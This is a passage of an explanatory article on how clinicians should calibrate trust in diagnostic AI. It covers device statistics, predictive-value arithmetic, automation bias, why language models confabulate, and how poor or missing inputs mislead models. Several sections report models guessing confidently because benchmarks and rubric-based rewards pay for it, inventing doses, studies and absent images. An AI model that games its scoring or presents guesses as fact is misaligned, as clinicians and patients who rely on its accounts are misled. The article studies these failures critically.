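# Trusting AI diagnostic tools: confabulated findings, poor input data and the clinician's duty to check

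## What does it mean to trust a diagnostic AI the right amount?

Diagnostic AI is software that detects, scores or names a possible disease from patient data. Some programs read one type of image, such as a photograph of the retina. Others compute a risk from the health record, and large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text, answer clinical questions in prose. Most of this software is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Clinical decision support dates back to the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s, whose rules a clinician could follow line by line. Current models use statistical patterns that can rarely be read this way, so the clinician has to decide how far to rely on an output without being able to retrace how the software reached it.

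How many doctors are in this position depends on what one counts. In March, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) announced that 81% of US physicians in its latest survey use AI in their practices, against 38% in 2023. The full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (AMA, 2026), shows that the 81% combines the 72% who named at least one use of AI in their practice with 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Being unsure hardly counts as use, so 72% is the better figure and the one to compare with the 38%. Only 17% reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarise medical research and standards of care. A doctor who asks an LLM about the usual work-up for a symptom might well report that as summarising, so 17% may be an underestimate. The figures are self-reports from 1,342 physicians, and the AMA cautions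 that some of the growth may reflect doctors getting better at recognising when they are using AI.

The other common measure is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices authorised for sale. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, found 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiovascular medicine for 154. In *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from his own company, GigHz, the radiologist Pouyan Golshani plausibly suggests that radiology leads because it already had digital images, common file standards and systems for sending scans to the person who reads them.

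Authorisation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Mesko counted 1,553 of the devices as cleared through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not to run a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device cleared up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Such a search will miss some studies, but surely not enough to explain so large a gap.

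Mesko also reports that no authorised device uses generative AI. This is hard to confirm from the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, because the July 2025 version does not identify LLM functions, which the FDA left to a future update. The list also omits software that falls outside device regulation. If Mesko is right, the AI that physicians most often say they use is largely unreviewed by the FDA.

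### What reaches the clinician

A narrow image reader does one task on one type of image. It may draw a box around a suspected nodule, outline a layer of tissue, grade severity or give only a conclusion. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026), an essay on clinical reasoning, distinguishes assistive tools, whose output a clinician interprets, from autonomous tools, which reach a conclusion without a physician's review. Its main example of an autonomous tool is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina taken in a primary care clinic and returns a decision on whether to refer the patient for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes.

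An image-reading AI has few possible outputs, so evaluators can compare each one with a reference answer and count the errors. The reference answer is usually the judgement of experts, who disagree, so even this count is somewhat uncertain.

A clinician's options for checking a doubtful output depend a good deal on the image. Hanhart and Zohar describe Lebovitz and colleagues' ethnography of radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital. Radiologists reading chest CTs could scroll through adjacent slices, change the contrast and look up earlier scans to investigate an unexpected mark. Those reading a single hand X-ray had almost no such options. Radiologists in only one of the three departments worked to reconcile the tool's output with their own reading. In the other two, clinicians accepted or dismissed outputs without scrutiny.

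A risk score reaches the clinician as a number or an alert, often without the clinician requesting it. The software computes it from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record, so there is no image to re-examine. Someone has to choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who are ill but raises more false alarms. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

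Diagnostic tools vary widely in how well they perform in practice. Hanhart and Zohar cite pooled AUROC values of 0.959 to 0.974 for software that screens for diabetic retinopathy in real clinics. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, a score for sepsis, which is a life-threatening response to infection. An external validation found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

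An LLM's output is prose, such as a list of possible diagnoses, a summary of the chart or, in versions that accept images, a description of a scan. Clinicians read it much as they would read a letter from a colleague, which is hazardous because fluent writing is no sign of accuracy. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may over-trust polished outputs, which can include confabulation (false or unsupported statements written in the same confident tone as true ones).

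LLMs are also harder to measure. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices built on generative AI. According to Mondaq's summary, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), these devices accept open-ended inputs and can give different outputs to similar ones, so nobody can test every case in advance. The FDA is considering an approach closer to how medicine examines trainees, with a benchmark of clinical knowledge and safety behaviour followed by confirmation under real or clinically representative conditions. The FDA's paper does not commit the agency to any approach. For now, evaluators can report how an LLM scored on a chosen set of cases, or how many false statements and omissions reviewers found in a sample of its answers. Neither result gives a clinician a single error rate that applies to every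 question.

### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Both start from the truth about the patient and describe what the tool does. A clinician works in the other direction, with a flag in hand and the truth unknown, and so needs the positive predictive value (PPV): the share of flagged people who have the disease. That figure depends on how common the disease is among the people tested:

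$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity tests 1,000 people in a screening programme where 2% have the disease, and 1,000 people in a specialist clinic where 20% have it.

| Per 1,000 people | Screening (2% prevalence) | Specialist clinic (20% prevalence) |
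|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 20 | 200 |
| People with the disease and a flag | 18 | 180 |
| People without the disease but with a flag | 98 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% (18 of 116) | 69% (180 of 260) |
| People with the disease among the unflagged | 2 of 884 (0.2%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

The software is identical in both columns. In screening, about five flags in six are false alarms because so many of the people tested are healthy. In the specialist clinic, roughly two flags in three are correct. A clinician who trusted the flags equally in both settings would trust them far too much in screening or far too little in the clinic. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, which favours the tool.

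Hanhart and Zohar report that IDx-DR had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in its pivotal trial. They note that the investigators deliberately recruited extra patients likely to have the disease to get enough cases, so prevalence in the trial differed from that in an ordinary clinic. If 25% of the people tested have the disease, the trial's figures imply that 76% of positive results are correct and about one negative result in 22 is a miss. At 10% prevalence, only 51% of positive results are correct, but about one negative result in 65 is a miss.

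### Trust calibration and how to measure it

Trust calibration means matching one's reliance on a tool to how reliable the tool is for the case at hand. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to automation research and a 1987 study by Muir, who proposed a model for calibrating people's reliance on decision aids. The paper graphs a system's actual trustworthiness against the trustworthiness its user perceives, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Users who trust the system too much may misuse it, and those who trust it too little may abandon it.

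Medicine has examples of both too little trust and too much. Clinicians override many medication alerts because so many are irrelevant, and they can override an important one as a result. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with faulty software, relied on it too heavily, and patients were severely harmed. One limitation of the graph is that it gives each system a single level of trustworthiness, whereas the tool in the screening example deserved quite different levels of trust in two clinics. A doctor's trust could match the tool's average trustworthiness and still be too high in one clinic and too low in the other.

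Clinicians over-rely on a tool when they follow its wrong outputs and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. If researchers know the correct answer to each case, they can measure both, usually as the share of wrong outputs that clinicians follow and the share of right outputs that they reject. Both measures are needed to judge how well a clinician relies on the tool. Suppose a tool reads 100 scans and gets 80 right. One doctor accepts 72 of the right readings and 15 of the wrong ones. Another accepts all 80 of the right readings and 7 of the wrong ones. Both agreed with the tool 87 times, so a hospital that logged only agreement would see no difference between them. Yet the first doctor followed 75% of the wrong outputs and rejected 10% of the right ones, while the second followed 35% of the wrong outputs and rejected none of the right ones.

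Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than the evidence for it warrants, is one explanation for over-reliance. Counting how often doctors follow wrong outputs cannot establish it, because a doctor may have made the same mistake unaided. Careful experiments therefore record the doctor's own answer before showing the tool's. Following a wrong output can also be reasonable. If 69% of flags in a specialist clinic are correct, it makes sense to order a further test after each one, even though 31% of those tests will find nothing.

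These definitions fit an output that makes a claim, but they fit less well when the tool raises no alert. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating the absence of an alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe, however often the tool misses cases. Their example is a chest X-ray tool with 95% sensitivity for lung nodules. When a patient's nodule is among the 5% it misses and it marks nothing on the scan, the radiologist may look less carefully, and the record will later show an ordinary human oversight with no trace of the software's role.

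This is a thought experiment and a hypothesis; Karraz and Shahin report no data on how often it happens. They also argue that requiring clinicians to commit to their own judgement before they see the tool's output cannot help here, because clinicians have nothing to react to when the tool flags nothing. That seems too strong. The requirement fails if it applies only to flagged scans, but a department could apply it to every scan. Their worry still stands, though it varies by setting because, as the table shows, an unflagged patient in the specialist clinic is about twelve times as likely to have the disease as one in screening.

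Trust calibration, which concerns how a person uses a tool, is easily confused with probability calibration, which is a property of the software alone. A model has good probability calibration if the findings it rates as 80% likely are true 80% of the time. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. A doctor can ignore a model whose percentages are accurate, or can learn that a model's "95%" means about 70% in practice and discount it accordingly. Good probability calibration also doesn't make a tool useful. If 2% of the people in a screening programme had a disease, software that assigned everyone a 2% risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help identify who had it. Calibration across all patients can also hide error in some of them. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a model may return a probability of 0.94 while being systematically miscalibrated for a particular subgroup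 or imaging device.

### Trust or reliance

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a diagnostic AI at all. Hanhart and Zohar describe the dispute between Hatherley, who holds that nobody can properly trust a medical AI, and Ferrario and colleagues, who hold that one can. Hatherley argues from ordinary usage that trusting a colleague differs from relying on a bridge, because a colleague who lets someone down has betrayed them by breaking a commitment the colleague could have kept. Software makes no commitments and cannot be held responsible, so clinicians can rely on it but cannot trust it. On this view, the term "trustworthy AI" is a category error, and a course in "calibrated trust" teaches the same mistake.

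Ferrario and colleagues define trust in a way that doesn't require the trusted party to make commitments. On their account, trusting a medical AI means relying on it while relaxing one's monitoring and control of the things that make it reliable. A doctor who compares every marked nodule with the scan is relying on the tool, but she trusts it only once she relies on it without making those comparisons.

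Hanhart and Zohar adopt this definition and argue that if trust means relying on something while checking it less, a curriculum meant to calibrate trust in outputs cultivates the attitude it should guard against. They would have clinicians trust the people and bodies behind the tool: the developer who chose the training data, the regulator, the hospital that bought the product and whoever monitors it locally. Those parties can break a commitment and be held accountable for it. Hanhart and Zohar think clinicians should rely on the output for a particular patient rather than trust it, and only in proportion to how well someone has validated it.

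Hanhart and Zohar concede that this may partly be a quarrel over words. For measurement it is, because the share of wrong outputs that a doctor follows is the same whether one calls the attitude trust or reliance. But the dispute matters when deciding what can justify a doctor in not checking. Hanhart and Zohar argue that regulatory clearance, adoption by the hospital and published accuracy are good grounds for trusting the apparatus, but that even together they do not justify relying on the output for one patient. They give three reasons why depending on software differs from depending on a colleague. A doctor can ask a radiologist, but not the software, to defend a reading. A radiologist's misses are scattered, whereas a model tends to miss the same kinds of patient in every hospital that uses it. And the model's accuracy was measured on a population, while the decision concerns one person.

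The argument about repeated errors is the most persuasive of these because it identifies something specific a doctor can check, namely whether the patient belongs to a group on which the tool does badly. The argument from populations would also count against blood tests, whose sensitivity and specificity are measured in populations too. Doctors apply those figures to individuals every day using predictive values. A PPV of 16% is information about the flagged patient, and it becomes more informative as the comparison group more closely resembles that patient in age, disease history and the scanner used. Hanhart and Zohar come close to granting this when they compare diagnostic software to a drug, since a prescriber must know a drug's indications and harms but doesn't need to know how to synthesise it.

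A radiologist who rereads every scan as if the tool had not been used may catch more disease but saves no time, and clinics often buy the tool partly to save time. Those clinics intend radiologists to check somewhat less. The definition from Ferrario and colleagues is useful because it treats checking less as a separate step that requires evidence about the tool's errors in patients like the clinic's own.

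## Why do AI systems confabulate, and how often do they do it in medicine?

An LLM produces false clinical statements by the same process as true ones. Developers train the model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. When a clinician asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and repeats these steps. None of these steps checks the answer against a textbook or the patient.

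Suppose a doctor asks for the starting dose of a rarely used drug in a child with kidney failure. The training text contains many sentences about children's doses, so the model has learned that such an answer gives a number in milligrams per kilogram, followed by a frequency. But perhaps only one of those sentences, or none, gives the number for this drug. Several numbers are then about equally likely, and the model picks one. It writes the rest of the answer to fit that number, so it may go on to explain why a wrong dose is suitable. The answer will read just like one about paracetamol, whose dose appears many times in the training text.

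Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tried this with a fact that follows no pattern at all. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. (Semantic entropy, a method for detecting confabulation, exploits this kind of disagreement between repeated answers.)

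Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, and their explanation turns writing into a problem of classification. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them errors picked at random, and sort it into valid and invalid. A language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

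$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of statements it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. δ measures a kind of miscalibration, which they argue is small after ordinary training. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the fraction is tiny. If the training text never gives the date, the model sorts statements about it little better than chance. Then err_iiv approaches one half, and the lower bound on false output approaches 100%.

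Their result includes an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. After initial training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. Much of medicine is easier to predict because it follows patterns (a drug whose name ends in "-pril" almost certainly lowers blood pressure). The dose of a rare drug or the cut-off for an unusual test is more like a birthday, because it is harder to infer from a pattern.

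Kalai and colleagues argue that confabulation requires neither errors in the training text nor next-word prediction, though people often blame one or the other. Their lower bound on the error rate holds even when every training statement is true, and it applies to any model fitted to the distribution of human text, however it generates words. A model could still avoid confabulation by always replying "I don't know", but it would be a very poor model of how people write.

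### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further after this first stage, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues think confabulation persists because the field judges models by tests scored like school exams, in which a right answer earns a point and a blank earns the same as a wrong answer.

Some simple arithmetic makes the incentive explicit. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering, which is more than zero only if

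$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for a wrong answer, any chance of being right makes it worth answering. A penalty of 1 point raises the confidence needed to justify answering to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

Suppose two models face 100 questions. Each can answer 70 correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. One abstains on those 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 right and 24 wrong, and scores 76 if wrong answers aren't penalized. It ranks higher even though it made 24 false statements and the other model made none. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer would give both models 70, and deducting a full point would drop the guesser to 52.

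*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most widely cited benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, as grading answers right or wrong and giving no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also describes a second source of pressure, which is that developers often train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model can then earn a higher rating for inventing a detail than for admitting doubt.

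Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination will do little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, and that the scoring of those benchmarks should change. The argument about incentives seems right, but it doesn't establish how much of the confabulation in current models comes from scoring. They also cite work in which training on human ratings reduced hallucinations. It is also hard to pick one penalty for wrong answers that suits all of medicine. A 90% confidence threshold might suit a question about a dose. Applied to a list of possible diagnoses, it would remove most of what makes the list useful, because a doctor wants to see the dangerous condition that has a 10% chance of being the cause, clearly labelled as a possibility.

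### Hallucination, confabulation and false positives

Most computer scientists call these errors hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues use the word too, but note that the errors differ fundamentally from the human perceptual experience. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a model perceives nothing. Some authors think "confabulation" describes the output better. The word refers to how some patients with memory disorders fill a gap with a false account, fluently and with no intention to deceive. It is still an analogy, and it misleads if it suggests a breakdown, because the model is working normally when it makes these errors.

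A false positive from a narrow image classifier differs from an LLM's confabulation. When a nodule detector marks a blood vessel, it makes an error in the task it was built for, and the radiologist can check the marked spot. The hospital can also raise the threshold to reduce false marks. An LLM, however, can introduce a finding, an allergy or a journal article that nobody asked about. One answer may contain dozens of separate claims, and no single threshold applies to them all. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* draws the same contrast between conventional medical AI and foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs).

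The two mistakes share an origin. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model generates falsehoods to the extent that it fails to tell true statements from false ones, much as a detector can fail to tell nodules from vessels.

### Four kinds of false statement

Researchers have divided medical confabulations in several ways, but four kinds matter most to someone reading an output.

An LLM may invent a fact about the patient. In 2024, Wael Salloum of the clinical AI firm Mendel told MDedge about summaries that stated "no known drug allergies" for patients who had such allergies. This error is particularly dangerous because the sentence is ordinary. An LLM can also repeat someone else's falsehood. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) describes a test of nine leading models, which could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes.

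An AI system may state false medical information. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of advice to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache. Paracetamol is a sensible choice but the dose is too high, so a reader who checks only the drug will miss the error.

An AI system may reason badly from true facts. In another example, a study shows that a drug can help people with severe, treatment-resistant depression, and the system's answer is that the drug is effective for depression. Each fact about the study is correct, but the conclusion covers far more patients than the study did.

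Finally, an AI system may invent a reference, such as a "recent medical study" that doesn't exist, to support a treatment. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported on a study in which widely used LLMs could not back up their medical claims.

These categories of error overlap in practice, since a missed drug allergy can lead to a bad treatment recommendation and a fabricated study can support it. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses seven categories, among them unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. Omissions, in which an answer leaves out something the case required, need separate consideration because there is no false sentence to find.

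When LLMs summarise charts, they seem to contradict the record more often than they reason incorrectly. A study reported by MedCity News (2024) found 271 inconsistencies about medical events in a set of summaries, compared with 53 cases of incorrect reasoning and one error of chronology. These counts come from 2024 models and a task that requires little inference, so they don't show whether the same is true of diagnosis.

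### Where errors start when a model reads an image

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) tested 11 models on 7,031 questions about medical images, drawn from four existing collections. The models answered each question in three written stages. Visual recognition describes the image, knowledge recall states the relevant medical knowledge, and reasoning integration combines the two. For example, a model asked which kind of MRI scan a picture shows should observe that the fluid in the brain is bright, recall that fluid is bright on a T2-weighted scan and dark on a T1-weighted one, and conclude that the scan is T2-weighted.

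A wrong final answer doesn't show which stage failed. In one case from Yang and colleagues, the correct answer is "fat", but a model could answer "abscess" because it misread the image, used a false medical rule or made a faulty inference. So they gave the model a correct version of one or more stages, let it complete the rest, and recorded whether the answer improved. They also judged each later stage only after correcting the earlier ones, so that the same mistake wasn't counted twice.

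Averaged over the 11 models and four collections, visual recognition contained an error in about 50% of cases, knowledge recall in 25% and reasoning in 10%. What helped most depended on the questions:

| Question set | Gain from correcting the image description | Gain from correcting the medical knowledge | Gain from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 15.5 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 12.7 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
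| MedFrameQA (several images per question) | 13.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 13.8 | 33.4 | 43.4 |

*Average gain in correct answers, in percentage points.*

The models' errors on the radiology questions came mostly from misreading the image. Giving the models a correct description of the image fixed 73% of their wrong answers, while giving them correct medical knowledge fixed 29%. Lack of medical knowledge was a bigger problem on the expert-level questions. On those questions, a correct image description also made 22% of the originally correct answers wrong, so some of those answers probably hadn't depended on an accurate reading of the image.

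Qwen3-VL-Flash answered 63.6% of the questions correctly, although its image descriptions contained errors in 52.1% of cases. Those percentages add up to 115.7, so in at least 15.7% of cases it gave a correct answer with a faulty description. Some of the errors may have been in irrelevant details. Even so, a radiologist who confirmed the diagnosis could not assume that the findings in the same report were correct.

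The test has weaknesses. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the "correct" stages, and Yang and colleagues kept those that supported the known answer. This filtering may have left knowledge stages that nearly give away the answer, which would inflate the gain from supplying them. A related model judged the errors, although two people with medical backgrounds checked a 10% sample and agreed with it on about 90% of the stage labels. The questions resemble exam questions, and the test does not cover long reports or real clinical decisions.

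Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the three-stage answers. On the radiology questions, training on final answers alone cut its rate of visual errors from 32.3% to 28.2%, while training on all three stages cut it to 22.6%. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.8% with the first method and to 83.7% with the second, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen little difference between them.

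### How often newer models err

Measured rates of confabulation depend on which questions researchers choose and what they count as an error. For example, *Addressing benchmarking gaps* uses a test set that includes 131 prompts kept because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinated on every one. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but a rate measured on them can't be used to estimate how often the models confabulate in an ordinary clinic.

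Models have improved. In ClinHallu, the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B made visual errors in 65.9% of cases and knowledge errors in 45.5%. For Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, the figures were 41.9% and 18.7%. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 25.8% and 4.0%, and answered 80.1% of the questions correctly. None of the 11 models tested was a developer's largest, so the best systems of 2026 may do better. Knowledge errors fell much faster than visual ones, but even Gemini-3-Flash misdescribed about one scan in four, so someone still needs to check the scans.

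LLMs also seem to perform better on whole cases than on their parts. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026) reports a study that tested 21 general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, during 2025 on 29 standardised cases presented in stages. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they performed poorly at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A poor list isn't necessarily a confabulated one, but a doctor consulting an LLM early in a real case needs the list long before the final diagnosis is available.

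The evidence is mixed on whether models specially trained on medical text confabulate less than general ones. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which introduced Google's MedGemma, three physicians rated each answer to a set of open-ended medical questions. They rated 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's answers inaccurate, against 18.5% for Gemma 3 4B, the general model of the same size. *MedVH*, a benchmark for models that take images, found that medical models hallucinated more than general ones, despite scoring higher on standard medical tasks. The medical models it tested had been given extra training on small datasets, which may explain the difference. In ClinHallu, MedGemma 4B answered 53.2% of the questions correctly, against 64.3% for the newer general model Qwen3.5-4B. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat the word "medical" in a product's name as evidence of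 fewer false statements.

Measured hallucination rates also depend on who judges the output. Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *MedHalu* that LLMs were significantly worse than medical experts at detecting medical hallucinations, and in some cases worse than laypeople. Giving the models an expert's reasoning improved their detection. Automatic judges are more reliable when they have a reference answer to compare with, as in ClinHallu, but many published rates come from one LLM judging another's output.

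In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians annotate LLM responses to real medical cases and surveyed clinicians in several countries about their experiences with medical hallucinations. Physicians can judge better than software whether an error would have mattered to the patient, but their time is expensive, so such datasets stay small.

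### What retrieval and step-by-step reasoning leave

Kim and colleagues also tested the two most common remedies. In retrieval, the software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its conclusion. Both reduced hallucination, but a non-trivial amount remained.

Retrieval helps with rare facts. If the dose of an unusual drug appears once in the training text, the model may well produce the wrong number, but if it is given the right page of a formulary, it only has to copy the dose. The search can still return the wrong page or an outdated one, and a model can contradict text it has been given. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three, although the word was in the question. Similar errors occur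 in chart summaries. MDedge reported that when Mendel tested GPT-4o and Llama-3 in 2024, almost every summary contained at least one hallucination, even though the models had the records as input.

Step-by-step reasoning helps a model with inference. Writing out that a patient is taking warfarin makes the next sentence more likely to mention bleeding, and a contradiction between two steps may show up before the conclusion. But each step also becomes input to the next, so an early mistake carries through. ClinHallu's results suggest that this is a serious limit for images. Its models all wrote their answers in steps, and reasoning was already their strongest stage. They mostly made mistakes in describing the image or recalling medical knowledge.

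Neither remedy removes the reward for guessing. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis applies to reasoning models and to models that search, because a model can still be uncertain after searching and will score better on most benchmarks by guessing than by declining to answer.

### Errors that evaluation rubrics miss

Many medical evaluators have moved from right-or-wrong grading to rubrics, which list points that a good answer should include or avoid. An LLM then checks each answer against the list. Clinicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, one of the best-known of these evaluations, and included negative criteria as well as positive ones. In principle, the negative criteria penalise dangerous statements, as Kalai and colleagues would want.

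In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues tested whether scoring medical answers against a rubric detects errors in them. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. A second model then inserted one of 13 types of error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or a fabricated study, and left the rest unchanged. The team scored both versions against the same rubric, and the most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high received a score indistinguishable from the safe answer's.

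Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a paired version of the AUROC, the probability that the original outscores the altered answer, counting a tie as half. HealthBench had the highest value, 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. The original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the answer with the error did. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, perhaps because its rubrics average about two criteria per question, against more than 11 in HealthBench. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in most comparisons for only three of the 13 error types. Ties remained the most common outcome when the researchers regraded 2,039 pairs with two other models, so a weak grader can't be the whole explanation.

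Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the inserted error would change diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on only 69% of pairs, and most of the disagreement was over error types such as overconfidence, which does not necessarily change what a doctor does. The clinicians were unanimous about wrong doses and wrong thresholds, which were among the errors that rubrics detected worst.

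A rubric catches an error when one of its criteria covers the fact that the answer got wrong. A clinician writing criteria for a question about chest pain will think to require urgent referral, so the rubric catches advice to wait. But nobody can list in advance every wrong number an answer might contain. When Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics in a separate test on known hallucinations, the share of tied scores on the hardest cases rose from 3.6% to 39%.

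In the scoring argument, L is still 0 for an error that the rubric misses, because the answer loses no points. This affects training as well as league tables, because developers have begun to use rubric scores as rewards. If a criterion requires treatment details, a model trained this way is rewarded for adding a specific dose and loses nothing if the dose is wrong. Farrow and colleagues cite work showing that training on rubric scores can make answers more complete but less factually accurate.

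One attempted repair added a criterion for each known error type. This caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but the criteria specified exactly what the grader should look for. They also led the grader to flag genuine studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. The other repair split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, the search flagged the inserted error in about 78% of cases. It also flagged at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

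## What happens when the input is poor, incomplete or missing?

A diagnostic AI works from a photograph, measurements or text rather than examining the patient, and mistakes can enter at every step between the patient and the software. Even a model that never confabulated would give a wrong answer if someone sent it another patient's scan.

| Step | Example of a fault | What the software receives |
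|---|---|---|
| Taking the image | The patient moves, the room is too bright, or the clinic's scanner differs from those in the training data | A blurred, dark or unfamiliar image |
| Sending it | The upload fails, or someone opens the wrong file | No image, or a good image of another patient |
| Recording | A doctor copies an old note forward, or a nurse enters a child's 44 pounds as 44 kilograms | An outdated finding, or more than twice the true weight |
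| Transcribing speech | Software adds a sentence that nobody spoke | A fluent note containing a false statement |
| Typing the request | A doctor leaves out a test result, or assumes an event that never happened | An incomplete question, or one with a false premise |

Software can measure blur or detect an all-black image. A child's weight wrongly recorded as 44 kilograms, or a scan from another patient, is harder for it to detect because each looks normal on its own. A person or program has to compare the input with a second source, such as the child's age or the name stored with the image.

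### Rejecting a bad image

One defence is for the tool to refuse input it can't read reliably. Google tried this in Thailand with software that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examined its use in 11 clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, and the software rejected about 21% of the first 1,838 images. The protocol sent patients with rejected images to a specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital on another day. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they thought a rejected image looked healthy, and they spent time trying to retake photographs.

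The rejections were cautious, since a blurred photograph can hide disease. But accuracy measured only on accepted images leaves out patients who may go undiagnosed because their images were rejected. Suppose a tool detects 90% of the disease in the images it accepts, but rejects the images of 21 out of every 100 patients with the disease. It detects the disease in 71 of the other 79. If only half of the rejected patients see a specialist, the programme finds about 82 of the 100 cases, although the tool's advertised sensitivity is 90%.

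General models that accept images usually have no separate step for rejecting unsuitable ones, and may diagnose from an image that lacks the relevant evidence. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers covered the main skin lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma 4B for a diagnosis. It gave one in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the researchers asked for a description first, the model declined in 72% of cases but still diagnosed the hidden lesion in more than a quarter.

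### Images that never arrived

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the image altogether. They use "mirage" for cases where a model describes an image it never received, without any sign of doubt. The model invents the whole image, whereas in an ordinary confabulation about a scan it adds a false detail to a real one.

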